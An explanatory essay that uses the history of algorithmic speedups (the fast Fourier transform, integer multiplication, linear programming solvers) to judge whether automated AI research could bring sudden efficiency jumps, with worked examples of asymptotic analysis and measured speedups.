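# What classical algorithmic breakthroughs suggest about sudden speedups from automated AI research

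## What a speedup is and what the question asks

Algorithms are step-by-step procedures for solving stated problems, such as sorting a list or multiplying two numbers. Now and then a researcher finds a procedure that solves an old problem in far fewer steps, so the same computer can solve it in less time. AI systems have begun to make some of these discoveries, which raises the question of whether to expect AI to abruptly become much cheaper or more capable if AI systems do algorithm research. The history of algorithms is relevant because it includes decades of cases in which a better idea alone made a computation faster.

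Automated AI research means using AI systems to design and test better AI systems. Efficiency matters for forecasts because a better training algorithm runs on the chips a company already owns, so capability could rise without new factories. Some forecasters also expect better AI to find better algorithms, which would make AI better still. This loop is called a software intelligence explosion.

How abruptly the gains come matters as well as how large they are. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues that steady progress gives more warning of coming capabilities and makes it easier to prepare regulation, whereas sudden jumps break from previous patterns. Progress can be fast without being abrupt, a distinction the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* also makes. Efficiency that triples every year grows 59,049-fold in a decade, but the growth rate stays the same,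 so anyone tracking the trend could predict the gains.

Researchers have looked for historical evidence on this question before. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined six areas of algorithm research to learn how algorithms would probably improve after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected cases of past jumps, from ships to explosives, to estimate their base rate, which is how often they happened per opportunity. That rate could serve as a starting estimate for AI. Progress is harder to measure in algorithms than in ships, though, because a "faster" algorithm can mean several things.

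### Counting steps

One programming problem is to find the run of neighbouring entries with the largest sum in a list of numbers, some of them negative. The obvious program tries every starting point and every end point, and adds up everything in between. With n numbers in the list, there are up to n starting points, n end points and n additions for each pair, so the work grows roughly as n × n × n. A faster program reads the list once. At each entry, it computes the largest sum of any run ending there, which is either the new entry alone or the new entry plus the previous such sum, whichever is larger. It also stores the largest sum found so far. This takes a few operations per entry, so the work grows in proportion to n. For a list of 100,000 numbers, according to Programming Pearls' *Algorithm Design Techniques*, the slow program takes fifteen days and the fast one five milliseconds, a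 ratio of about 260 million.

The letter n stands for the input size, such as the number of entries in a list or digits in a number. An algorithm's asymptotic running time is how the number of operations grows as n gets very large, ignoring constant multipliers. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give the example of putting file names in alphabetical order, which might take 0.5(n² + n) operations. For 1,000 names that is 500,500 operations, and the smaller term contributes only 500 of them. Algorithm designers drop the smaller term and the multiplier of one half, and write O(n²). Formally, O(n²) means that, for some fixed number C, the algorithm never needs more than C × n² operations once n is large enough.

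The table shows the number of steps for five common running times, with every multiplier set to 1. Here, log n is the number of times n must be halved to reach 1.

| Input size n | n | n log n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 33 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | a number of 302 digits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million | about 20 million | 1 trillion | 1 billion billion | a number of 301,030 digits |

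At a billion steps a second, the step counts in the bottom row would take a thousandth of a second, a fiftieth of a second, 17 minutes, 32 years, and a time too long to have physical meaning. At n = 10, a user would hardly notice a difference between the five programs.

The last column shows exponential growth. The others are polynomial, or nearly so, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than n raised to some fixed power. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. One dial with ten digits is easy, four dials allow 10,000 combinations, and fifty dials are almost impossible. Faster hardware barely helps, because if a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer twice as fast can handle an input only one unit larger in the same time. Only a polynomial algorithm removes this limit.

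It also follows that the size of an asymptotic improvement depends on n, so anyone who reports a speedup has to give the n it applies to. Going from n steps to log n steps is a twofold gain at n = 4 and a fourfold gain at n = 16. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson calculate that the improvement over the first algorithm is 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million.

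### Constant factors and crossover size

Asymptotic notation leaves out a multiplier called the constant factor, which can be large. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer's memoir of speedups, describes a biochemical simulation that ran about a hundred times faster after the programmer rewrote it from Python into C, a faster language, and tweaked it a little. In another test, the programmer multiplied two matrices (square tables of numbers) with 1,000 rows and columns each. A plain Python program took over two minutes and a tuned library took about 40 milliseconds, a ratio of more than 3,000. The programmer credits most of that difference to compiled code and better use of the processor's fast memory, neither of which would change the asymptotic running time.

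Constant factors can also make a new algorithm slower than the old one. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a list of n entries and a new one takes 100 × n log n. The new method has the better asymptotic running time, but it is slower on lists with fewer than about 1,000 entries because the multiplier of 100 outweighs the slower growth. The input size above which a new algorithm beats the old one is its crossover size. Some algorithms have a crossover size larger than any real input, and computer scientists call these galactic algorithms.

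Whole-number multiplication shows how the crossover works in real software. The method taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. As Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover the Perfect Way to Multiply* recounts, Andrey Kolmogorov asserted in 1960 that no general procedure could do better, and Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old in his seminar, found a faster one within a week. Karatsuba's method splits each number in half. The school method would then need four products of half-size numbers, but Karatsuba's needs only three, plus some extra additions and subtractions. Repeating this for each smaller product reduces the running time to about n^1.585.

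The time those extra additions take determines the crossover. GMP's *Karatsuba Multiplication*, part of the manual of a free software library for arithmetic on very large numbers, gives both methods' running times for numbers that fill N machine words. The school method takes aN² + bN + c, where a, b and c depend on the program and the processor. One round of Karatsuba's splitting takes ¾aN² + (1½b + d)N + 3c + e, where d and e account for the extra work. This reduces the N² term by a quarter but increases the other terms. If we ignore the constant terms, the two times are equal at N = (2b + 4d)/a. GMP can switch to Karatsuba's method at as few as 10 words, or roughly 190 decimal digits on a 64-bit machine.

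When a programmer speeds up the inner loop of the school method, the formula's *a* gets smaller and the crossover size goes up, so better engineering of an old algorithm can delay the point at which a new one becomes worth using. GMP uses seven algorithms in turn as the numbers grow, according to GMP's *Multiplication*, and the last uses the fast Fourier transform, a technique from signal processing. The crossover size also depends on the hardware. For squaring a number, GMP's *SQR_FFT_THRESHOLD* (2025) lists the switch to that last method at 1,376 words on an Apple M1 processor and 3,264 words on an IBM Power10.

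*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* offers the rule of thumb that asymptotic improvements turn out to be either useless in practice or very large, often a thousandfold or more. One of its examples is an algorithm that Facebook published for estimating how close a user is to each friend. Reducing it from n⁴ steps to n² cut the number of steps by a factor of 250,000 for a person with 500 friends. This is one programmer's experience, largely with code that nobody had optimized, so it is weak evidence about problems that specialists have worked on for decades. Integer multiplication is one such problem. In *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, Harvey and van der Hoeven reached a running time that theorists had sought since 1971, but van der Hoeven told Quanta Magazine that the most they could hope for was a threefold gain over the methods already in use.

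### Worst case and typical case

An asymptotic running time usually describes the worst case, the number of steps the algorithm will never exceed on any input of size n. Sherry and Thompson measure progress in this way. Users mostly care about the running time on the inputs they actually have, which can be much shorter than the worst case. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one entry, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and then does the same to each group. A simple version that always picks the first entry is very slow on a list that is already in order, because each division splits off only one entry. Sorting a million entries then takes about 500 billion comparisons, compared with around 28 million if the entries are in random order.

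A theorist can improve a guarantee without making anybody's program faster. Programmers can also make software thousands of times faster on customers' inputs while the best guarantee anyone can prove stays the same.

### Measuring a jump

A jump is a single gain in efficiency well above the previous trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate. The measure comes from the study of technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

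Efficiency tends to grow by percentages, so for algorithms the sum needs logarithms. If efficiency had been growing by a fraction r each year, and a discovery multiplies it by g at a time t years after the last improvement, then

jump in years = log g / log(1 + r) − t.

When a tenfold gain arrives within a year of the last improvement, t hardly matters. Such a gain is worth about 40 years of progress in an algorithm family (all the algorithms that solve one stated problem) that improves by 6 percent a year, the median rate Sherry and Thompson give for problems of size 1,000. That is far above the ten-year threshold. Where efficiency triples every year, the same gain is worth 2.1 years and falls well short of the threshold. The size of a jump in AI, measured in years of progress, therefore depends on the pace of software progress, which is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to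 reach a fixed AI capability.

Algorithms fit this measure awkwardly because, as Sherry and Thompson describe, their progress comes in large but infrequent steps. Suppose a family of algorithms has averaged 6 percent improvement a year, then stands still for 40 years and then gains tenfold. Under the AI Impacts rule, this is not a jump, because the gain only returns the family to its trend. Its users would still see the computation they need fall by 90 percent at once. AI Impacts also requires at least two earlier data points to establish a trend, and the average family in Sherry and Thompson's collection has had only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm. For many problems, the "old rate" therefore has to come from the wider field.

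Whether an advance counts as a sudden jump depends as much on the measure used as on the trend it is compared with. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive energy per unit of weight, but found no clear progress in explosive energy per dollar. Similarly, a new algorithm can greatly reduce the maximum number of steps a computation is guaranteed to need without a similar jump in speed on a real machine.

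### Four tests for a breakthrough

Four tests put the historical cases on a common footing.

1. **How large was the gain at the sizes people used?** Multiplying two numbers of a billion digits by the school method would take a modern computer roughly 30 years, by Quanta Magazine's estimate. The method that Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published in 1971 does it in about thirty seconds on a laptop, according to CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers*. That is a gain of some thirty million-fold for people who compute digits of pi, and of nothing for people who multiply ten-digit prices.

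2. **How suddenly did it come?** Karatsuba's improvement took a week. The last stretch, from the 1971 method to n log n, took 48 years, with no progress until 2007 and then a string of small steps. A chart that shows only the first and last algorithms would hide the difference.

3. **How long did it take to reach practice?** Robert Gallager devised low-density parity-check codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data, in 1960. The decoding algorithm asked too much of the computers of the day, and engineers largely ignored the codes until the 1990s. A forecaster who dated that breakthrough by its publication would have been wrong by more than thirty years.

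4. **How many other problems did it help?** Faster multiplication speeds up the search for large prime numbers and many other computations that have multiplication inside them. Other algorithms serve one purpose. A gain elsewhere in computing makes AI cheaper only if training or running a neural network uses the operation that got faster, and only if that operation made up a good part of the bill.

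## The fast Fourier transform

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) is probably the best-known case of an algorithm that made a common computation thousands of times faster. James Cooley of IBM and the statistician John Tukey published it in 1965. It computes the discrete Fourier transform, which takes n measurements and works out how strongly each of n frequencies is present in them. In an example from IBM Research, the measurements are the heights of a sound wave at regular intervals, and the transform turns them into a list of numbers, one for each frequency. Its uses include compressing audio and image files, solving differential equations and pricing stock options, according to MIT News (2012).

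### From n² steps to n log n

Call the measurements x(0), x(1) and so on up to x(n−1). Output number k is

X(k) = x(0) + x(1)·w^k + x(2)·w^2k + … + x(n−1)·w^(n−1)k

Multiplying by the complex number w rotates a point by one nth of a full turn, so w^n = 1 and w^(n/2) = −1. Each of the n outputs is a sum of n terms, so the direct method takes about n² steps.

Many of those steps repeat the same work. If n is even, we can collect the terms with even-numbered measurements and the terms with odd-numbered ones separately. The even terms are x(0) + x(2)·w^2k + x(4)·w^4k and so on. This is itself a Fourier transform, of only n/2 measurements, because w² rotates a point by one (n/2)th of a turn. Call its outputs E(k). The odd terms have the same form once we take out a common factor of w^k, and we can call the outputs of that smaller transform D(k). Then, for k from 0 to n/2 − 1,

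X(k) = E(k) + w^k·D(k)

X(k + n/2) = E(k) − w^k·D(k)

The second line has a minus sign because half a turn changes w^k into −w^k, while E and D repeat after n/2 outputs. One multiplication, one addition and one subtraction therefore give two outputs. Programmers call this step a butterfly, after the shape of its diagram.

If the measurements, numbered from 0, are 1, 2, 3 and 4, then n = 4 and w is a quarter turn, which is the imaginary unit i. The even-numbered measurements are 1 and 3, and their two-point transform is their sum and difference, 4 and −2. The odd-numbered measurements, 2 and 4, give 6 and −2. Combining these results gives X(0) = 4 + 6 = 10, X(2) = 4 − 6 = −2, X(1) = −2 − 2i and X(3) = −2 + 2i.

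If n is a power of two, we can keep halving until each transform has one measurement, which needs no work. Let T(n) be the number of steps for n measurements, and count one step per output for the butterflies. Then

T(n) = 2T(n/2) + n, with T(1) = 0.

The halving has log n levels, and each level takes n steps in total, so T(n) = n log n. For n = 2^20, or about a million measurements, n log n is about 21 million, while n² is about 1.1 trillion, or about 52,000 times as many steps.

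The exact ratio depends on what counts as a step. In *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series*, Cooley and Tukey (1965) gave an upper limit of 2n log n operations, each a multiplication followed by an addition. The figure in the documentation of FLINT, a current software library for number theory, is ½n log n, which includes only multiplications. For a million measurements, the gain ranges from 26,000-fold to 105,000-fold under these conventions.

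### An idea 160 years old

Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out the essentials of the fast Fourier transform in about 1805. He wanted to interpolate the orbits of asteroids from evenly spaced observations, and *The FFT* (Rockmore, 2000) suggests that the prospect of a huge hand calculation motivated him. Gauss did not publish the method, which appeared in Latin in his collected works in 1866.

*The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (Cooley, 1987) describes several later rediscoveries of parts of the algorithm. G. C. Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos published the halving step in 1942, in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, which few specialists in numerical methods read. In 1948, L. H. Thomas ran a large Fourier calculation on punched-card machines, using a method he had generalized from a library book. In 1958, I. J. Good published a full account of a similar algorithm,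 which splits n into factors that have no common divisor greater than 1. Such factors cannot all be small, so Good's algorithm is slower than repeated halving.

The physicist Richard Garwin brought the idea to people who needed it. At a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisory committee, Tukey showed Garwin that if n = a × b, the work falls from n² to n(a + b), and that repeating the split reduces it to n log n. In late 1963 Garwin took the idea to IBM's research centre and asked Cooley, a recent hire, to program the method. Garwin described a problem about helium crystals, but Cooley later learned that he cared far more about using distant seismometers to detect Soviet nuclear tests, since the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. Cooley did not see the importance of the job and put his own research first until Garwin began telephoning him and sometimes his manager.

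An IBM patent attorney who attended a seminar on the method raised the possibility of patenting it. IBM staff met and decided to put the algorithm in the public domain, which is partly why Cooley wrote the paper. In the paper, published in April 1965, Cooley and Tukey reported that their program transformed 8,192 points in about eight seconds on an IBM 7094. If each operation had taken the same time, the direct method would have needed about 40 minutes.

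The FFT was adopted quickly. Garwin was passing the program to personal contacts before the paper came out. One geophysicist, Lee Alsop, tried it on 2,048 samples from a seismograph record of an earthquake and got the promised speedup, along with much better accuracy. IBM then bought full-page advertisements for the result in *Scientific American*. About a hundred people, including heart surgeons, geologists and oceanographers, attended workshops on the FFT in 1967 and 1968. One participant, Janine Connes, had records of about 512,000 measurements of infrared light from planets, more than the fast memory of any existing machine could hold. The workshop helped Connes find a way to compute the transform, and an atlas of the spectra came out in 1969. Cooley puts the speedup at about 12,800 times for a record as long as Connes's and about 100 times for one of 1,000 samples.

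At Sherry and Thompson's median rate of 6 percent a year, a hundredfold gain would take about 79 years. People processing signals got most of that gain within about four years. A chart of the best algorithm known to anyone would show the same jump in 1805, more than a century before any machine could run it.

### Was the idea lacking, or the computers?

Danielson and Lanczos gave approximate times for doing the calculation by hand, which Cooley reprints. They listed 10 minutes for 8 coefficients (output numbers), 25 for 16, 60 for 32 and 140 for 64. With an n² method, each doubling would have quadrupled the time, so 64 coefficients would have taken 640 minutes. The gain at the largest size they listed was therefore less than fivefold, which was useful but modest. Lanczos valued the method as much for checking errors as for saving labour. The two remarked that one could apply the halving step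 "twice or three times" if desired, but nobody working by hand had a reason to apply it twenty times.

By 1965, high-speed electronic computers had been in use for about twelve years and already had more work than they could handle. Analog-to-digital converters, which turn a varying voltage into a list of numbers, could produce several hundred thousand samples a second. With that many samples, the fast Fourier transform is thousands of times faster than direct calculation. So for most of the 160 years, the algorithm lacked computers to run it and demand for its use.

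This doesn't explain the last dozen years, though. In 1953 Cooley programmed a method of analysing signals for Tukey, mainly attractive because it avoided large Fourier transforms, which took so much computation. The 1942 paper was already in print. Philip Rudnick, at an oceanographic institute, did program the FFT from that paper, but told Cooley only after 1965, explaining that he had only wanted to analyse his own data. Lloyd Welch, a mathematician at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, derived an FFT without knowing of any earlier work when a colleague needed one. Both the idea and the machines existed in that period, but people who had one often did not hear of the other. Cooley calls Rudnick's silence a failure of communication, and says Garwin made the same point in a 1969 lecture about the FFT.

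Cooley concludes that researchers should occasionally look through papers from before electronic computers for discarded tricks. The FFT only partly supports this, since it is one case and we remember it because the old idea turned out to be valuable. It became valuable because typical inputs had grown from dozens of numbers to hundreds of thousands, so a search of old literature seems most likely to find something useful where hardware or input sizes have recently changed a lot. An AI system that had read everything might have removed the twelve-year delay, but it could not have done much about the 150 years before that.

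### Multiplying numbers with the FFT

The FFT spread widely partly because it also speeds up convolution, an operation that combines two lists by multiplying entries and adding up the products in a sliding pattern. Moving averages, digital filters and many statistical calculations are convolutions. Computing a convolution of two lists of length n directly takes about n² steps. But if we transform both lists, multiply them entry by entry and transform the result back, we get the same answer in about n log n steps. One early user, Tom Stockham, used such methods to remove background violins from old Enrico Caruso recordings. A textbook that Rockmore cites lists 77 applications, and the list is not meant to be exhaustive.

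Multiplying whole numbers is a convolution followed by carrying. Vitalik Buterin's *What AI math is like* (2026) works through 1234 × 5678. The method multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other and adds the products that belong in the same column. The column sums are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying starts from the right, where 32 leaves a 2 and carries 3, then 52 + 3 = 55 leaves a 5 and carries 5, and so on, giving 7,006,652. The FFT finds the column sums without computing all sixteen digit products. For four-digit numbers it saves nothing, because the transforms take more work than the products they replace. To avoid rounding errors, the example uses remainders after division by 337 instead of complex numbers. This works because 337 is larger than any column sum.

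When the numbers are very long, the computer also has to multiply the entries inside the transform, which adds steps. The 1971 method of Schönhage and Strassen takes about n log n × log log n steps for n-digit numbers. In 2007 Martin Fürer replaced the log log n with a factor that grows even more slowly. Harvey and van der Hoeven removed this extra factor by turning the multiplication into a set of Fourier transforms in many dimensions, with every side length a power of two, which an existing method could compute very fast. Their algorithm is galactic, meaning that it helps only with numbers too large to arise in practice. Henry (2025) gives the scale at which it takes effect as 2^(1729^12), a number with about 2 × 10^38 digits.

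### Gains since 1965

Later work on the FFT itself brought much smaller savings. In 1968, R. Yavne set a record for the fewest additions and multiplications that stood for more than thirty years. *A modified split-radix FFT with fewer arithmetic operations* (Johnson and Frigo, 2007) describes a method that needs about 6 percent fewer operations. *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity* (Alman and Rao, 2023) reduced the count to 3.75n log n. The 1965 algorithm needed 5n log n, so only the constant factor improved, by a quarter in 58 years.

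Tuned libraries aim to reduce the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which takes up most of the running time of a real FFT program. *Implementing FFTs in Practice* (Johnson and Frigo, 2008) reports that the vast majority of implementations use some variation on the 1965 Cooley–Tukey algorithm. Even changes aimed at memory don't always help. FLINT's developers tested a version that divides the data into blocks to suit the processor's fast memory, and found no gain up to about a million points. In 2012, researchers at MIT presented a new algorithm that beats the FFT on signals in which a few frequencies dominate, which are common in practice, but it doesn't improve the worst case.

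In 2025 it was still an open question whether any algorithm could beat n log n in general, according to Queiroz, Vilela and Monteiro in *Fast Computation of the Discrete Fourier Transform Square Index Coefficients*. Mathematicians had proved that n log n steps are necessary, but only for restricted classes of algorithms. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for example, assumes that the algorithm never multiplies by a constant larger than 1.

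AI systems settled the question in autumn 2026, when OpenAI published an algorithm that takes n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, with ε = 10^−13. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now". Within a week of its release, others had raised ε to about 0.001 with a computer-checked proof, according to the tracking site Big O Speedrun. In November Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, reached 0.00302, using an OpenAI coding tool throughout. For a million points, even that value saves less than 1 percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

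A much larger improvement followed on 24 November, when OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps is about n × √(log n). Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the proof gives an algorithm that needs only slightly more steps than this and shows that no algorithm can need fewer. The proof counts each weighted sum of two numbers as one step, allows any constants as weights, and ignores memory use. For a million points, log n is 20 and its square root about 4.5, so Maier estimates a saving of at most four- to fivefold before constant factors, and expects MRI scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT. In this model, another asymptotic gain like that of 1965 is therefore impossible for the general problem. The 1965 gain was about 52,000-fold at this size, and only about fivefold remained.

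Multiplication also turned out to be possible in asymptotically fewer than n log n steps. In July 2026, Murtagh (2026) still described the best possible speed as a mystery in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. OpenAI's method, released that October, takes n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps with ε = 2^−182, and others had raised ε to about 0.0016 by 12 October. Harvey (2026) wrote in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of OpenAI's other new results "were at least supposed to be true", whereas experts had widely believed n log n to be optimal for multiplication.

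Harvey considers the improvement enormous, because for large enough n a factor of (log n)^ε exceeds everything gained between 1971 and 2021. At practical sizes, however, the earlier gain is larger. For billion-bit numbers, the earlier factor of log log n is about 5, while (log n)^0.0016 is about 1.005. Constant factors put the new method at a further disadvantage, and Buterin classes it as galactic.

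The new method also reuses the kind of split that Good published in 1958, in which the factors of the transform length share no common divisor. It chooses a length that is a product of different primes, arranges the data in a box with one side for each prime, and transforms along the sides. The primes still can't all be small, but they grow only about as fast as log n, and other known algorithms handle transforms of prime length efficiently. The method saves time by carrying out the butterflies along many sides of the box at once.

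## Linear programming

The fast Fourier transform owes most of its gain to one idea. Linear programming, a way of finding the best plan under limited resources, has had similarly large gains. People often cite it as evidence that algorithms can improve faster than computers. Its progress is easier to measure because researchers can run old and new versions of commercial programs on the same machine.

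### How the simplex method works

Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y stools a week. A table earns $200 and takes four hours of work, while a stool earns $100 and takes one. The workshop has 25 hours and can sell at most five tables. With profit in hundreds of dollars, the linear program is

maximize 2x + y, subject to x ≤ 5, 4x + y ≤ 25, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The program is linear because the profit and the limits are weighted sums of the variables. The allowed plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 25). Plans with equal profit lie on parallel lines. If we slide such a line towards higher profit, it leaves the region at a corner, or along an edge that includes one, so we only need to check the corners. Their profits are 0, 10, 15 and 25 respectively, so the workshop should make 25 stools and no tables.

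Checking every corner is impractical for larger problems. With 50 variables that can each range from 0 to 1, the region has 2^50 corners, about a million billion. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better neighbouring corner. It stops when no neighbour is better. Because the region has no dents, that corner is the best overall.

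Dantzig's rule is to follow the edge that increases the variable that earns the most per unit. From (0, 0), we make tables until we reach the sales limit at (5, 0). Next we add stools until we reach (5, 5). Each table we then give up frees four hours, enough to make four stools, which is a net gain, so the last move is to (0, 25).

The first substantial problem solved this way was finding the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods, which took 120 person-days by hand (Bixby, 2012, *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*). In 1951 an early computer solved a problem with 48 equations and 71 variables in 18 hours, using 73 moves (Bixby, 2022, *Linear Programming*). There are about 3 billion billion ways to choose 48 of the 71 variables, and each could define a corner, so 73 moves was remarkably few.

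### The worst case and the ellipsoid method

In the workshop example, Dantzig's rule visits all four corners, even though the best one is next to the start. The example is a small version of a construction Victor Klee and George Minty published in 1972. With d variables, their region has 2^d corners, and Dantzig's rule visits every one. With 50 variables, a computer making a million moves a second would need about 36 years.

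Real problems rarely behave like this, and the number of moves is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints. As Recht (2026) describes in *Galactus the Devourer*, Jack Edmonds had already warned in 1965 that judging algorithms by their guaranteed running time, as his own paper proposed, could hold back useful ones. He gave the simplex method as a case where nobody knew how good the algorithm was.

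Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programming can be solved in polynomial time. His ellipsoid method starts with an oval (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions) large enough to contain the answer, and tests its centre. If the centre breaks a limit, that limit shows which half to discard. If the centre is allowed, the method discards the half with lower profits. It then draws the smallest oval around the remaining half and repeats.

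However, the new oval is almost as big as the old one when there are many variables. With d variables, each round multiplies the volume by about e^(−1/(2d)). The volume shrinks by over 20 percent per round with two variables, but by only 0.05 percent with 1,000, so shrinking it tenfold then takes about 4,600 rounds. The ellipsoid method also tends to run close to its worst case, while the simplex method usually does far better than its own.

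According to Bixby, programmers quickly abandoned the ellipsoid method for solving linear programs. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) adds that no version of it has ever performed satisfactorily, despite serious attempts. The method was very important in theory, because it also proved that many other optimization problems have polynomial algorithms. But researchers working on those problems went back to a form of the simplex method, giving up the polynomial guarantee for much better results. So even an improvement from exponential to polynomial time made almost no difference to how fast anyone could solve a linear program.

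### Karmarkar's method and the reply from simplex

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T Bell Laboratories published a polynomial method with a better guarantee than Khachiyan's that was also practical. It travels through the interior of the region instead of along the edges. In a common later form, called a barrier method, the computer adds a penalty for approaching an edge. For the workshop, it would maximize

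2x + y + μ × [log x + log y + log(5 − x) + log(25 − 4x − y)].

Each logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the plan approaches one of the limits, which keeps the plan inside them. μ sets the strength of the penalty, and the method gradually reduces μ. The best plan is about (1.3, 13.9) when μ is 10, (0.4, 22.4) when μ is 1 and (0.05, 24.7) when μ is 0.1, approaching the true answer of (0, 25). Each step takes more work than a simplex move, but a solver needs few of them. In figures that Bixby reproduces, an early barrier program took 9 to 33 steps on airline crew-scheduling problems with 1,688 to 45,083 variables.

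Other researchers disputed both the speed and the novelty of Karmarkar's method. Bell Laboratories announced large speedups over the simplex method but kept the details of its program secret, so outsiders could not check the speedups. AT&T patented the method, but its commercial product, KORBX, largely failed. Researchers also noticed a close connection with barrier methods that Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick had developed in the 1960s. This connection led to the barrier program OB1, which was generally available by about 1991. Bixby writes that OB1 and better simplex programs together put an end to KORBX.

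Before Karmarkar's paper, people generally thought that linear programming software had improved about as far as it could. Competition from barrier methods changed that, as a problem from United Airlines shows. The airline had a model for assigning aircraft to flights, with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, and promised to buy computers from Cray Research if someone could solve it. In 1987 the first version of CPLEX, Bixby's simplex program, ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding a plan that met all the constraints. OB1, which used a barrier method, later solved the model in 20 minutes, and a Cray employee advised Bixby to give up on the simplex method.

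Bixby instead tried it on the dual, a mirror-image problem that every linear program has. The workshop's dual is to find a price u for an hour of work and a price v for the right to sell a table that minimize 25u + 5v. What goes into each product must cost at least as much as the product's profit, so 4u + v ≥ 2 and u ≥ 1. The solution is u = 1 and v = 0, which gives a total of 25, the same as the workshop's best profit. In many real models, many constraints meet at the same corner, and the simplex method can spend a long time there without making progress. Bixby guessed that the airline's dual would have less of this problem, and also changed the rule for choosing an edge to favour the steepest one. All four times in the table are for one version of CPLEX on one workstation.

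| Method | Time on the airline model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary simplex | 27,765 seconds |
| Dual simplex, Dantzig's rule | 2,440 seconds |
| Barrier | 1,400 seconds |
| Dual simplex, steepest edge | 273 seconds |

The final program was about 100 times faster than ordinary simplex and five times faster than the barrier method. It used the dual simplex method, which Carlton Lemke had proposed in 1954. For decades, programmers had used that method almost entirely for one step in solving harder problems. Like the FFT, it was an old idea that became valuable once somebody had a reason to develop it.

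### The 43-million-fold example

Bixby measured the effect of all this work by running CPLEX versions from 1988 to 2004 on a fixed set of problems. The baseline was the ordinary simplex method, and the later software used whichever of ordinary simplex, dual simplex and barrier was fastest on each problem. Bixby reports that better algorithms made the software about 3,300 times faster on average. Computers became about 1,600 times faster over the same period, for a combined speedup of more than 5 million times.

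A more famous figure comes from a single production-planning model described by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. The model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors sped it up by a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms by 43,000, which multiplied to a 43 million-fold improvement. In 2010 the US president's science advisers cited this example to support their claim that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from hardware.

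The 82 years was calculated, not measured directly. The figures match a test in Bixby (2015), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, on a model with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. On the same 2 GHz Pentium 4 computer, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for a slower 1988 computer, gives 82 years.

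All three versions used Dantzig's simplex method, so the 43,000-fold gain involved no new guarantee and must have come from better ways to do each part of the work, such as choosing edges and solving the equations that each move requires. Programmers learned to exploit the fact that almost all entries in a large table of constraints are zero.

In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson object that the production-planning model is a single case study, so it may not reflect progress in algorithms for other problems. It isn't typical of linear programs either, since its gain was 13 times Bixby's average. Large models tend to gain most. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 1997 and 2001, CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on average across 677 linear programs, but more than 20 times faster on those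 with over 500,000 constraints. In the late 1980s, users were struggling with models of about 1,500 constraints that took almost three hours to solve. None of them had a 400,000-constraint model to run, so the 43,000-fold figure overstates how much the new software helped users at the time.

### When the answer must be a whole number

Many plans only make sense in whole numbers, since an airline can't assign half an aircraft. A linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer program. Solvers first ignore this requirement and solve the ordinary linear program. If a variable that must be whole comes out at 3.5, the solver creates two new problems, one with the variable at most 3 and the other with it at least 4. It repeats this process, discarding any problem that can't produce a better plan than the best whole-number one found so far. Solvers also add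 constraints called cutting planes, which exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 onward, on 1,892 real mixed-integer problems. Every version ran on identical computers, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. Bixby compared each version with the one before, using the problems that at least one of the two could solve. Multiplying the average speedups gave a total speedup of about 29,500-fold.

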